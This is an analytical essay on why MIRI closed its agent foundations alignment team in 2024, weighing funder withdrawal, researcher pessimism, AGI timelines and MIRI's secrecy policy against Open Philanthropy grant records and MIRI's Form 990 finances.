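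One reader of the update defended the work, arguing that its failure so far was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried to develop original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Conceptual progress can be hard to see until shortly before it arrives. For example, physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, and then Einstein published special relativity.

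This is a good argument against certainty, but it is less useful for deciding how to spend money under a deadline, because we remember the cases in which a breakthrough came and forget the odd research programmes that never had one. It also supports new people with new assumptions more than MIRI's existing team. A LessWrong commenter agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the work MIRI had been funding probably wouldn't yield much, but thought it wrong to extend that judgement to all agent foundations research. One of the commenter's examples was research on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would arrive at many of the same high-level concepts.

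### How the team ended

In January 2024 MIRI still said that it was continuing its alignment research and expanding its research staff. Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* shows that the team's future was already in doubt or soon would be. He wrote that deciding what to do with the team took up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

MIRI was hiring during those months. In the April newsletter, Harlan Stewart, who had just joined the communications team, announced a new technical AI governance group to study how regulators could make and enforce rules for AI. The group had two members, including Thiergart, and MIRI wanted five to eight by the end of the year. Stewart repeated that MIRI was supporting various technical research programmes. In *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024), he reported that it was closing one of them, the Visible Thoughts Project. The project,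 announced in November 2021, was meant to build training data that would lead AI models to reveal more of their inner workings. MIRI had considered it relatively promising, though still a long shot, and had offered a bounty of more than $1 million to attract someone who could run it.

MIRI and its agent foundations team parted ways in June. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI advanced quickly, they became increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time, and they moved on to other priorities. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and thanked its members for their years of service. People rarely criticize a team in a farewell notice, but Sabien was just as complimentary more than a year later, when he had less reason to be polite.

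MIRI's senior leaders considered giving the team a different focus, which would have saved the jobs but not necessarily the research. They also considered making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, as they had done with AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. The team would then have depended on restricted funding, money that donors gave only for it. MIRI decided that parting ways made the most sense but did not explain why it rejected the other two options.

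MIRI's refusal to provide fiscal sponsorship is the part of the decision that loss of hope explains least well. An organisation doesn't need much faith in a project to handle other people's donations to it, although it does take on legal responsibility and administrative work. In the discussion under MIRI's newsletter, one reader pointed out that MIRI was campaigning for a pause in AI development, and that a pause is meant to give people time to do something. The reader asked why MIRI wouldn't at least sponsor the research if it believed that people would eventually have to solve these problems, since even people with enhanced intelligence would benefit from having earlier work to build on.

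Bensinger replied that the leadership didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in this line of research to keep backing it. He added that he himself considered the work's existence net-positive. People sometimes misattribute that view to the leadership, but Bensinger says on his profile that his comments don't necessarily represent his employer.

He also said MIRI was open to alignment research and other work, whether or not it depended on a pause, as long as a project was promising and either suited MIRI or seemed unlikely to happen elsewhere. This is a stricter standard than a tiny scrap of hope. It may also answer the reader's question, since MIRI could have expected the team's members to continue without it. But Bensinger did not give this as the reason, and the team had no other home lined up when MIRI announced the team's departure.

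MIRI was still doing some alignment research later in 2024, "though much less than before", according to a member of its communications team (2024). In its end-of-year update, MIRI also wrote that it continued to support some alignment research, but that progress was far too slow to prevent disaster. The leaders therefore judged agent foundations less worth supporting than at least some other technical work, which a general belief that research could no longer help would not explain.

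Another commenter under the June newsletter at first thought that dropping the team was a serious mistake and drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the team's members, this person came to think that a separate organisation, which could raise its own money and choose its own agenda, would be healthier than staying with an employer that had no hope in the work. Someone else thought that the split might make it easier to get money from donors who disliked MIRI's politics. Both were supporters looking for the best in a decision they couldn't change, but the second point fits what Moskovitz had said about wanting distance from certain communities.

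### A funder inside MIRI

"Researcher retreat" describes Soares and Yudkowsky well enough, since they had built the programme, understood it, and stopped believing that it would work in time. It doesn't fit the team's members, who still intended to continue the research when they left, after MIRI had "eliminated" the team, in Demski's word. Several people, including some at MIRI, had advised Demski to keep going.

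MIRI's leaders were in effect the team's funders. The word "sponsored" suggests this, and MIRI's arrangements in 2023 make it fairly explicit. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so MIRI's board gave each a separate budget for such research, in addition to what the organisation funded as a whole. MIRI did not say whether the agent foundations team's salaries came from these budgets, but the arrangement helps to explain Bensinger's odd phrase "aggregate hope". A project could presumably survive with one enthusiastic backer or several mildly interested ones, and by 2024 agent foundations did not have enough support of either kind.

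Sabien gave a similar description of how MIRI chooses projects. He said that staff ask whether something is worth doing and then look for funding, either from MIRI's existing money or from allies who might pay for a specific project. In his experience, a project has a chance only if someone owns it and has a clear, ambitious vision for it. A team whose sponsors had both turned to other things was at a disadvantage under this system, however good its work was.

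MIRI's withdrawal is a different kind of evidence from an outside donor's refusal. Yudkowsky had argued that outside reviewers were too new to the problem to recognise progress on it, but that objection doesn't apply to him or Soares. Their loss of hope is probably the strongest expert testimony against the programme. But they were by then pessimistic about almost everything in alignment, so their poor verdict tells us less than the same verdict would from someone who still thought other approaches were going well.

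The practical effects also differed. The researchers kept their jobs when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI less than it might have, and MIRI looked for money elsewhere. But when MIRI withdrew, the researchers lost their salaries, their employer and their fundraiser at once. Other donors could also see that the people who knew the work best had stopped paying for it.

MIRI's closure of the work does not support the claim that outside donors deprived it of money. The two explanations agree if MIRI itself is counted as the funder that withdrew, but its leaders had reached their reasons themselves. Nothing MIRI published about the closure mentions a lost grant or a shortage of money.

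### Stopping the work and no longer asking for money

Researcher retreat can mean that people stopped doing the research or that they stopped seeking money for it, and at MIRI these happened at different times. MIRI held no formal fundraiser from 2020 to 2023. In a December 2020 update, it said this was because it had already received strong support and wanted its plans to be more settled before it made its case to donors. Its summary of the update on LessWrong described its funding situation as good. MIRI went on funding the agent foundations team's work for another three and a half years, even though it had largely stopped asking the public for money.

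In April 2024, MIRI announced that it planned to raise funds again because its staff was growing. The growth was in communications and governance. Two months later it let the agent foundations team go, so it no longer had any agent foundations researchers to raise money for.

This makes a fall in grants ambiguous. If MIRI received less after 2020, some of the drop could reflect its decision not to run fundraising campaigns, even while agent foundations work continued at its old size. After June 2024, researchers who were still as interested in the subject could receive little because they had no organisation to apply on their behalf.

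Applying for grants is also a different job from doing mathematics, and MIRI had done most of it for its researchers. Demski spent part of 2024 applying for grants and looking for jobs, then decided, for his own sanity, to mostly stop worrying about funding and return to research. He opened an account on Patreon, where supporters make regular payments, and wrote that he would much rather be paid by people who already valued his work than regularly justify it in applications. A researcher who feels this way may stop applying for grants without losing hope in agent foundations.

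## The view that one cause moved both sides

On a third view, funders withdrew and researchers retreated for connected reasons. In the common-cause version, rapid progress in deep learning separately convinced donors and researchers that powerful AI might arrive soon, which made slow theoretical work look less useful to both. In the mutual-influence version, MIRI's secrecy and pessimism gave donors reasons to hold back, and the donors' reluctance gave researchers reasons not to ask for funding.

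### Less time for theory

The common-cause view starts from a similarity between the two sides' doubts about the research. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. In 2024, MIRI leaders Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected the work to produce significant results in time.

In autumn 2023, MIRI polled its researchers on how many years remained until AGI, as defined by the forecasting site Metaculus, and most of them took part. The mean answer was 14.6 years and the median was 9, partly because one person answered 52. If ten people took part, the mean of the other nine answers would be about 10.4. The advisers' 20 years run out in 2036. The median answer (about 2032) falls within that period and the mean (about 2038) falls just outside it, but a majority of the researchers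 expected AGI in under ten years.

The advisers' condition also specified a method, deep learning, which the poll did not ask about. If Bensinger is right that MIRI's expected dates had barely moved, opinion may have changed most about the method after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prospect of dangerous AI without new ideas is arguably worse for agent foundations than an earlier date. A theory of ideal reasoning could still guide designers if AGI came in nine years from a new and more transparent design, but it has less to offer people enlarging a neural network whose reasoning nobody designed.

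MIRI felt short of time well before ChatGPT. MIRI (2017) wrote that its picture of the strategic landscape had changed, and that it was starting new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that haste was essential and that many at MIRI were "somewhat alarmed" by how fast machine learning was advancing. One attraction of the new programme was that MIRI could speed it up by hiring good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas it had only known how to speed up its earlier research by hiring an unusual type of mathematician. Short timelines therefore counted against agent foundations, because the work was slow and more money couldn't easily make it faster.

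Advances in deep learning gave donors a further reason to look elsewhere. In 2016 Open Philanthropy and its advisers already had the intuition that safety research was most promising when closely tied to cutting-edge AI development. Better AI systems gave researchers more work of that kind to do, and the field's total funding grew. Theory could become less attractive to donors by comparison even if nobody thought less of it. MIRI's leaders turned to policy, so the same technical progress may have drawn them and the donors away from theory in different directions.

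Open Philanthropy's grants up to 2020 don't fit this version well. MIRI's new research directions were meant to find an alternative to gradient descent, so the advisers' condition counted against them about as much as against agent foundations. Yet Open Philanthropy raised its support in 2017 and added more in 2019 and 2020, while deep learning was advancing quickly. It may not have expected transformative AI so soon, or it may have thought MIRI was worth a gamble anyway. Shortened timelines explain what MIRI's leaders did in 2024 better than they explain any decision by Open Philanthropy.

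### Research that outsiders could not see

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It introduced the policy alongside its new research directions, but MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) describes the policy as applying to its research overall, which included agent foundations.

Soares worried that a successful theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that users know how large the error could be. It doesn't speed anything up, so its discoverer can safely publish it. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself. Soares couldn't tell in advance whether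 MIRI's insights would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

He also thought that researchers who worried about this held back ideas, and he reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats. Explaining unfinished ideas also took time, and he doubted that outsiders gained much from them. For example, Michael Faraday filled notebooks with discoveries about electricity and magnetism, but most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into a few equations.

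MIRI's ideas were less likely to help others build more powerful AI if AGI was close, because others would have less time to develop them. Soares acknowledged this, but MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if they were short. MIRI therefore kept its research secret partly in case AGI was far off. By 2023 most of MIRI's researchers thought it was not far off, and MIRI could not recover the years of outside scrutiny it had given up.

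Soares predicted that the secrecy policy would make it harder to attract funding, because donors would struggle to tell whether the work was worth supporting. He expected MIRI to feel the full effect, which it accepted partly because money had become less of a constraint. Generous funding thus made MIRI more willing to keep its research secret, and the secrecy then left donors with less to judge.

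At least one donor stopped giving mainly for this reason. The donor had reviewed AI safety organisations every year since 2016 and had given to MIRI for many years because they considered its work groundbreaking. A month after the announcement, they wrote that they could not "in good faith" give to MIRI that year because of its lack of disclosure, and added that MIRI already had a large budget and large reserves. The donor thought that paying people who say their work is important but secret invites abuse, but that refusing to pay them encourages honest researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money. Major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it, but the donor knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

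Readers defended MIRI when the donor returned to the subject a year later. One argued that few outsiders had checked MIRI's work even when it was public, but accepted that Open Philanthropy had checked it and had given more money because of logical induction. A researcher funded by MIRI said that the policy did not directly affect their own work, most of which was public, and that donors could judge an organisation by what it published even if it kept other things private.

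That is a good reply in the case of agent foundations. Garrabrant and Demski continued to publish, so donors could still judge their research. But donors could not easily fund it separately. They had to give to MIRI, and most of MIRI's work was not public.

MIRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, kept supporting it despite the policy. Three months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended another two years of general support, totalling $2,652,500 after a later addition. It wrote in its grant write-up, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. A committee's combined judgments determined the amount. MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced the organisation's largest grant to date, $7,703,750 over two years, also from Open Philanthropy. Per year, that was about three times the 2017 grant.

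Secrecy may have mattered less to Open Philanthropy because it had never found MIRI easy to judge. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) lists trouble evaluating the research's technical quality as one reason the funder was cautious in 2016. Still, a single result that an outside expert could read and admire had helped most to change its mind. By publishing less, MIRI made another such result less likely to reach a sceptical funder.

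The secrecy policy may have harmed the research as well. Soares expected it to speed up research significantly on net. Demski's impression, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, was that secret research was significantly slower because it lacked the feedback that public research gets. He also felt somewhat burned out by it. People at MIRI thought that if they came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but it was unclear to him what. If Demski is right, secrecy was itself a common cause, because it slowed researchers' progress and let donors see less of it. Neither man offered a measurement, but Demski was writing after the policy had been tried.

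### Borrowed pessimism

MIRI's loss of hope could also influence people who had never studied its research. One online commenter argued that MIRI had been the first to fund AI safety research and still had plenty of money, but had concluded that the research was not worth funding. The commenter thought this conclusion should have some bearing on any discussion of other approaches with less money and fewer staff, given the experience and record of MIRI's leaders.

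The LessWrong commenter who refused to extend MIRI's verdict to all agent foundations was answering this argument. Besides natural abstractions, this person was optimistic about three other lines of research:

- singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how systems such as neural networks learn
- computational mechanics, which studies what a system must keep track of to predict a process
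- incomplete preferences, the study of agents that cannot rank every pair of options

As far as this commenter knew, only natural abstractions had come to Yudkowsky's or Soares's attention. The commenter also objected to citing an organisation in place of an argument, and thought that someone who couldn't defend MIRI's position without referring to MIRI should probably trust that position far less. The commenter suspected that the real disagreement might be about how well Yudkowsky and Soares could judge research directions.

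The objection about scope seems right. MIRI had closed one team and was still supporting some alignment research, but the first commenter wrote that it had stopped funding safety research altogether. This turned a judgement about one programme into a judgement about the field, and then into evidence about approaches MIRI may never have considered. The reply also has a weakness, because singular learning theory is closer to the study of trained neural networks than to logical uncertainty or tiling. Optimism about it is therefore only partly a defence of the field whose team MIRI closed.

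When MIRI announced its turn to policy in January 2024, one reader predicted this kind of influence, expecting MIRI to have little political success but to dissuade people from technical research. Others welcomed the change, and one thought research could continue once the necessary laws were in place. None of these people spoke for a funder. Their comments show that MIRI's pessimism was circulating as a reason to do less research, but not that anyone lost a grant because of it.

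If funders did defer to MIRI, they were only repeating its judgement. Their refusals should then carry less weight as evidence about the research than if each funder had studied agent foundations and rejected it.

### Applications nobody sent

Researchers who expect a refusal may decide not to apply. Suppose a grant is worth $100,000, the application takes a month, and the researcher thinks the chance of success is 5%. The expected return is $5,000, which may be less than the month is worth to the researcher. The funder never sees the proposal and may conclude that nobody wants to do the work.

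Agent foundations researchers had grounds to expect funders to turn them down. Open Philanthropy's doubts had been public since 2016, and anyone who believed Habryka's speculative account of who it would no longer fund had little reason to apply to it.

Applying for grants also gets in the way of research. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, 2025) argued that people who constantly have to make their work legible to others become much less productive, because doing so distracts them at best and usually distorts what they choose to work on. Mowshowitz was writing about grant applicants in general, but the problem is probably worse in agent foundations. Soares had admitted that MIRI's progress showed mostly in abstract arguments, with few practical demonstrations, so a researcher who has to impress an outsider within a few pages may well choose a different problem.

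Demski's preference for direct donations fits this account, but he had already applied for grants when he wrote his post. He is an example of someone worn down by applying rather than someone who never applied because they expected a refusal.

### Two reasons to keep going

Donors and researchers may both doubt that agent foundations research can produce results in time, but some people think this is a poor reason to stop. One of their arguments is that the main objection to the research would become weaker if MIRI's campaign to halt AI development succeeded. In January 2024, MIRI itself doubted that alignment research would produce results in time unless policy gave the field longer to work.

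A critic of MIRI's new strategy argued that the goal should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain useful insights. Five years of delay at two insights a year gives ten insights, but at a rate of zero it gives none. On this reasoning, an organisation that campaigns for the delay should care about who will be doing research during it.

Waiting to fund the research until a pause begins could make sense if the pause lasts indefinitely, because there would be time to build a field from scratch. If the pause is short or fragile, only a field that already exists can make full use of it. Another reader reasoned this way about research on mind uploading, and the same reasoning applies to agent foundations. Soares's account of the work strengthens the case for starting early. He thought that researchers could clear up some confusions only after others,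 so a large group hired at the last minute could not do all the steps at once.

The strength of this argument depends on the chance of a pause, which MIRI itself considered very unlikely. The time gained from a pause could also go to other work, such as enhancing human intelligence, which Soares and Yudkowsky wanted to come first.

The other argument is that AI could speed up the research. The supporter who drafted an open letter against closing MIRI's team wanted this kind of research to be ready for when AI could assist with it. Demski was also interested in using modern AI to speed up safety research. If they are right, deep learning shortens the time available but also lets researchers do more in that time, and progress that once took ten years might take two or three.

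AI that is good at mathematics would help most where the problem is already precise. For example, one of the tiling theorems by Demski and his colleagues relies on an assumption they consider unjustifiable. An AI system could search for a proof that needs a weaker assumption, and software could check the result. But Demski considers confusion about the relevant concepts the bottleneck in AI safety, and Soares wrote that precisely naming a problem is half the battle. Software can check whether a theorem follows from a definition of trust, but it can't check in the same way whether the definition captures what people need from a trustworthy successor.

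Open Philanthropy's review showed how hard it is for experts to agree on whether such work is progress, and AI could give them far more of it to judge. A good test would therefore start with a problem that researchers can state only vaguely, and compare how long they take, with and without AI, to find a definition that other experts accept. Proving theorems that people have already stated would be weaker evidence.

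AI mathematics could also give donors a reason to wait, since they might soon get the same theorems for much less money. The best counterargument is that someone has to choose the questions and recognise a good answer. That would justify funding a small group of experienced researchers, but not necessarily a large one.

### Telling the two versions apart

The order of events would help to distinguish a common cause from influence between the two sides. If progress in deep learning moved both sides independently, donors who paid no attention to MIRI should have become less interested in theory after the same advances that discouraged MIRI's leaders. If one side influenced the other, the second should have changed its mind later and for reasons that came from the first.

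The known order of events favours the view that a common cause moved both Open Philanthropy and MIRI's leaders. Open Philanthropy's advisers raised their concern about deep learning in 2016, when MIRI's leaders still believed in agent foundations, so they didn't get it from MIRI's later loss of hope. MIRI received its largest grant from Open Philanthropy in 2020, and its leaders attributed their later loss of hope to the speed of AI progress. A common cause could still have acted on the two groups years apart, because deep learning advanced over many years and could have convinced different people at different times. Mutual influence is more plausible for smaller donors and individual researchers, who were less able to judge the work themselves and had more to lose from a failed application.

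Private correspondence about refusals would be more direct evidence. If a funder told an applicant that theory was too slow, that would point to short timelines. If the funder said that MIRI had given up on theory, that would point to deference, and if the funder said that there was too little published work to assess, that would point to secrecy. Emails from researchers who decided against applying could show whether they expected to be turned down. This correspondence could still mislead. A grant-maker who came to expect AGI soon by reading Yudkowsky might cite short timelines without mentioning MIRI, which would make Yudkowsky's influence look like independent agreement.

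## Whether the grant records show a withdrawal

The amounts and dates of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI are public, though correspondence between funders and researchers is mostly private. The grants grew until 2020 and then apparently stopped, but MIRI began to scale back its alignment research about a year before the largest grant was due to end.

### Four grants

Between 2016 and 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended four grants of general support to MIRI, worth $14,606,250 in all.

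| Award | Amount | Term | Per year | How Open Philanthropy chose the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.50 million | To signal its attitude towards MIRI |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million | To cover about half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33 million | By averaging a committee's votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85 million | By averaging a committee's votes |

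Because the grants overlapped, MIRI's support grew faster than the yearly figures show. If the 2017 and 2019 grants were each spread evenly, together they gave MIRI about $2.6 million a year in 2019. When it announced the 2020 grant, MIRI also counted about $1.06 million still due from the 2019 grant, for a total of $4.38 million a year in 2020 and 2021. That was almost nine times the 2016 figure and roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets, which implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year.

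Some of the 2020 money did not come from Good Ventures. MIRI first reported that $1.46 million would come from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later ended the partnership, and MIRI added a note that other funders had provided the money and the grant's size was unchanged. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists $6,243,750, exactly $1.46 million less than the full grant. Good Ventures' share alone was about $3.1 million a year, two and a half times the 2017 rate.

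### How Open Philanthropy chose the amounts

Open Philanthropy chose the amounts in three different ways, so this growth may not reflect growing confidence. In 2016 it picked the figure that it felt would "most accurately signal" its attitude toward MIRI, and noted that it expected to give similar amounts to strong, but not the very strongest, academic researchers. It added that it did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs, but that MIRI's other contributions made up much of the difference.

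The 2017 grant followed a budget target. A funder that covers half of a group's budget will give more whenever the group grows, even if its opinion of the group stays the same. Half of MIRI's budget was then $1.25 million, which implies a total of about $2.5 million. By 2020–2021 the budget had nearly tripled, while Open Philanthropy's share of it had risen only from about 50% to 60%. The growth in yearly support therefore breaks down roughly as

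3.5 (support) ≈ 2.9 (budget) × 1.2 (share of budget)

Most of the increase after 2017 tracked MIRI's own growth, while MIRI was recruiting engineers for its new research directions. Larger grants also contributed to that growth by letting MIRI plan larger budgets. MIRI wrote in 2020 that the new grants put it in an "unexpectedly good position" to expand its research team, so it had probably expected less money.

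Open Philanthropy set the amounts of its 2019 and 2020 grants by averaging the votes of a small committee of its own staff and outside advisers. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, published by Open Philanthropy, describes the procedure. Members read material from several large grantees in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and met to discuss them. Each member then voted on how to divide a set budget among the organisations, and could vote to save part of it for later.

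An average can be high even when most voters are unenthusiastic. Suppose five committee members wanted to give MIRI nothing, $1 million, $1 million, $6 million and $12 million. The average is $4 million, although three of the five would have given $1 million or less. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement. The real votes may have been much closer together, but we can't tell from the size of the grant. MIRI's grant could also have grown because the committee had more money to divide.

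The committee was also comparing MIRI with other organisations in the same community, rather than judging whether agent foundations was better than other alignment research. Open Philanthropy had set up the committee partly because it found these grantees hard to understand and felt it wasn't overseeing them as well as it wanted to. Open Philanthropy warned that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations were deeper than they were. A donor who thought the 2020 grant followed a second thorough review of MIRI's research would have been making that mistake.

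Open Philanthropy's stated opinion was still sceptical in 2017 and hardly changed afterwards. Its 2020 write-up repeated word for word what it had written in 2019 about the pros and cons of supporting MIRI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) lists MIRI's planned activities as alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships, without mentioning agent foundations. Agent foundations had stopped being MIRI's main focus more than a year earlier. The two largest yearly sums are therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had come to believe in agent foundations.

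### How much of this went to agent foundations

MIRI did not publish a breakdown, but a rough estimate can help test whether Open Philanthropy's support for agent foundations fell. The estimate assumes that MIRI spent general support in the same proportions as the rest of its budget, and that half went to agent foundations in 2016, because MIRI planned to give the work half of its research time. Open Philanthropy's support for agent foundations would then have been $250,000 a year. When its total support for MIRI was $4.38 million a year, agent foundations would have received the same amount if it took only 5.7% of MIRI's spending.

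The share for agent foundations in 2020 is unknown. If we guess that it was between 10% and 25%, Open Philanthropy was paying about $440,000 to $1.1 million a year for the work. On these assumptions, its support for agent foundations rose even as the research became a smaller part of MIRI.

The assumption about proportions is the weakest part of the estimate. MIRI might have kept the agent foundations team the same size with or without the larger grants, and spent the extra money on engineers and support staff. Open Philanthropy's growing support would then have done little for agent foundations, but it would not have been a withdrawal, because the team would have been no worse off than before.

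### After 2020

Open Philanthropy appears to have given MIRI no general support after the 2020 grant. The best evidence is Open Philanthropy's total on MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a donor list that MIRI updated in April 2026. Known grants account for nearly all of that total.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| MIRI's total for Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 |
| Less the four general support grants | $14,606,250 |
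| Less a grant for MIRI's AI safety retraining project | $150,000 |
| Less four grants to AI Impacts | $1,115,000 |
| Remainder | $53,893 |

AI Impacts, the forecasting group that MIRI sponsored, belongs in this sum because MIRI received money on its behalf. Open Philanthropy sent it $100,000 through MIRI and later another $50,000 the same way. The other two grants were $345,000 for a survey of AI experts and $620,000 in general support in 2023. Their route through MIRI is inferred, but the amounts fit the total closely. Even if they didn't pass through MIRI, the gap would be about $1 million, much too small to be another grant the size of the one in 2020.

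If the inference is right, Open Philanthropy was still willing in 2023 to send MIRI money meant for AI Impacts. So the blacklisting Habryka suspected either had not started by then or did not apply to MIRI as a fiscal sponsor.

The 2020 grant ran out around February 2022. That month, Open Philanthropy closed the committee that had set the grant's size and gave the committee's work to two new teams, one of them for building the field of global catastrophic risks. About 71% of the general support MIRI ever received from Open Philanthropy had come through that committee. Any renewal would have needed a new advocate inside Open Philanthropy, so MIRI could have lost its funding even if nobody there had changed their mind about its research.

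The lack of a later grant has at least three possible explanations. MIRI may not have asked for one, Open Philanthropy may have refused, or the two may have agreed that MIRI didn't need the money. Neither organisation seems to have said publicly which happened.

MIRI's own statements best fit the idea that it didn't ask. In its 2024 end-of-year update, MIRI attributed its lack of fundraising partly to major support in 2020 and 2021. It also wrote that it didn't know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would support its new work on communications and policy. It said much the same about its past funders a year later. If Open Philanthropy, the largest of those funders, had recently turned MIRI down, MIRI would have known its answer. However, an organisation looking for donors has little reason to publicise a refusal, and MIRI could have discussed a renewal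 privately without running a public fundraiser.

The evidence for a refusal is Habryka's speculative claim that MIRI could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, and he didn't say that MIRI had applied. Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that it might not keep renewing its support, but this is weak evidence about 2022 because it gave MIRI more money after the warning.

An agreement that MIRI needed no more money would be harder to detect. Good Ventures did sometimes make the end of its support explicit. In March 2022, at about the time MIRI's 2020 grant ran out, it labelled a $500,000 award to the Center for Popular Democracy, a macroeconomic policy grantee, an "Exit Grant". It gave MIRI's grant no such label, which makes a formal exit less likely, though an informal understanding might have left no public trace.

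MIRI most likely didn't ask for funding in 2022. It was shrinking its research and considering what to do next, which is a bad time to persuade a sceptical funder. It is less clear whether MIRI asked in 2023 and 2024, when it was building new teams and planning to raise money again.

MIRI says that it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, when Open Philanthropy was paying it more than ever, so a loss of those grants cannot explain that cutback. When MIRI let the agent foundations team go in June 2024, MIRI's last general support grant had ended more than two years earlier. Open Philanthropy may have refused further funding before that decision, but a refusal would explain it only if MIRI needed the money to keep the team.

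### The 2026 gift

After MIRI turned to policy, it again received money from the fortune that had funded Open Philanthropy's grants. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz gave it $10 million in early 2026. The gift was larger than any of Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI and more than two-thirds of their total. MIRI described it as a donation from Moskovitz and did not mention Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name.

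Moskovitz's gift to MIRI is evidence that its ties to the rationality community had not permanently cut it off from his money. Either his wish for distance from that community had never ruled out funding MIRI, or he had changed his mind by 2026.

Moskovitz's support for MIRI does little to help the case for agent foundations, because MIRI was by then raising money for communications and governance and kept only a small amount of technical alignment research in house. A donor who thought theory was too slow could have supported MIRI because it had shifted away from theory. But Moskovitz may also have been responding to the growing urgency of AI policy, without having any opinion of agent foundations.

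### A constant sum in a growing field

Spending on AI safety has grown so much that agent foundations could have lost most of its share while still receiving as much money as before. Inside Philanthropy's *How Effective is Effective Altruism?* put Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient Giving's) 2021 grants for potential risks from AI at roughly $82 million. One estimate based on public grant listings put the funder's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and projected about $1 billion for 2026. The later figures may cover a somewhat wider range of work, so the nearly fivefold growth between 2021 and 2025 is approximate.

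Suppose, purely for illustration, that Open Philanthropy had spent $1 million a year on agent foundations throughout. This is near the top of the range estimated above for 2020–2021.

| Year | Funder's AI safety grants | Share for a constant $1 million | Sum needed to keep the 2021 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $82 million | 1.2% | $1.0 million |
| 2025 | $400 million | 0.25% | $4.9 million |
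| 2026 (expected) | $1 billion | 0.1% | $12.2 million |

The share falls by about four-fifths in four years and by more than nine-tenths in five. To keep it steady, the funder would have had to increase its spending on theory twelvefold. Agent foundations probably could not have used so much money so soon, since MIRI had struggled to hire suitable mathematicians. The share would therefore probably have fallen even if the funder's opinion had not changed.

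The same growth makes it harder to blame a lack of money for any refusal. The estimate for 2025 covers 226 grants averaging about $1.8 million. A $1 million programme in agent foundations would have been smaller than the average grant and used about 0.25% of the year's spending. If Open Philanthropy turned down a good application for such a programme, it must have had another reason, such as doubts about the research, worries about its reputation or the time needed to judge the work.

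The last of these reasons is easy to underestimate. Dewey spent 100 hours on MIRI's agenda in 2016 for a grant of only $500,000. The same effort could inform many grants in a large field where applicants use similar methods, but in agent foundations it might inform two or three. Coefficient Giving had about 70 people working on AI safety by 2026, according to the same estimate, so it could more easily spare the time if it wanted to.

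Other funders have grown too, and together gave roughly $150 million to AI safety in 2025. That is nearly twice what Open Philanthropy gave in 2021, though the total may count some money more than once. EA Funds is closing the LTFF and starting a larger fund for AI because it expects much more philanthropic money and thinks the field has too few organisations. Agent foundations lost its best-known organisation in 2024, so it may struggle to benefit even from donors who want to support it.

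## Whether MIRI had the money to continue

MIRI had two to three years of spending in reserve when it let the agent foundations team go, so a shortage of money did not force the decision. But donations had almost stopped, and MIRI was relying mainly on two gifts from 2021. It could have paid for the team for some time, but that would have left less money for other things it wanted to do.

### Income, spending and reserves

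The table's figures, in millions of dollars, come from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, where the news organisation ProPublica collects MIRI's Form 990 filings. American charities use this form to report their finances to the tax authorities each year. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed. The last column shows net assets divided by that year's expenses.

| Year | Revenue | Donations | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Years of spending |
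|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 4.4 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 23.8 | 4.5 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

By MIRI's own figures, its yearly expenses in 2019–2024 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022, after it had scaled back, to $7.7 million in 2020, when it had the most staff.

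At the end of 2020, MIRI's net assets would have covered little more than a year of spending, yet it kept the agent foundations team. MIRI was safer than this implies because Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI still had a year to run. But its reserves were still far smaller than when it closed the team in 2024, so their size can't explain why MIRI kept the team in 2020 but not in 2024.

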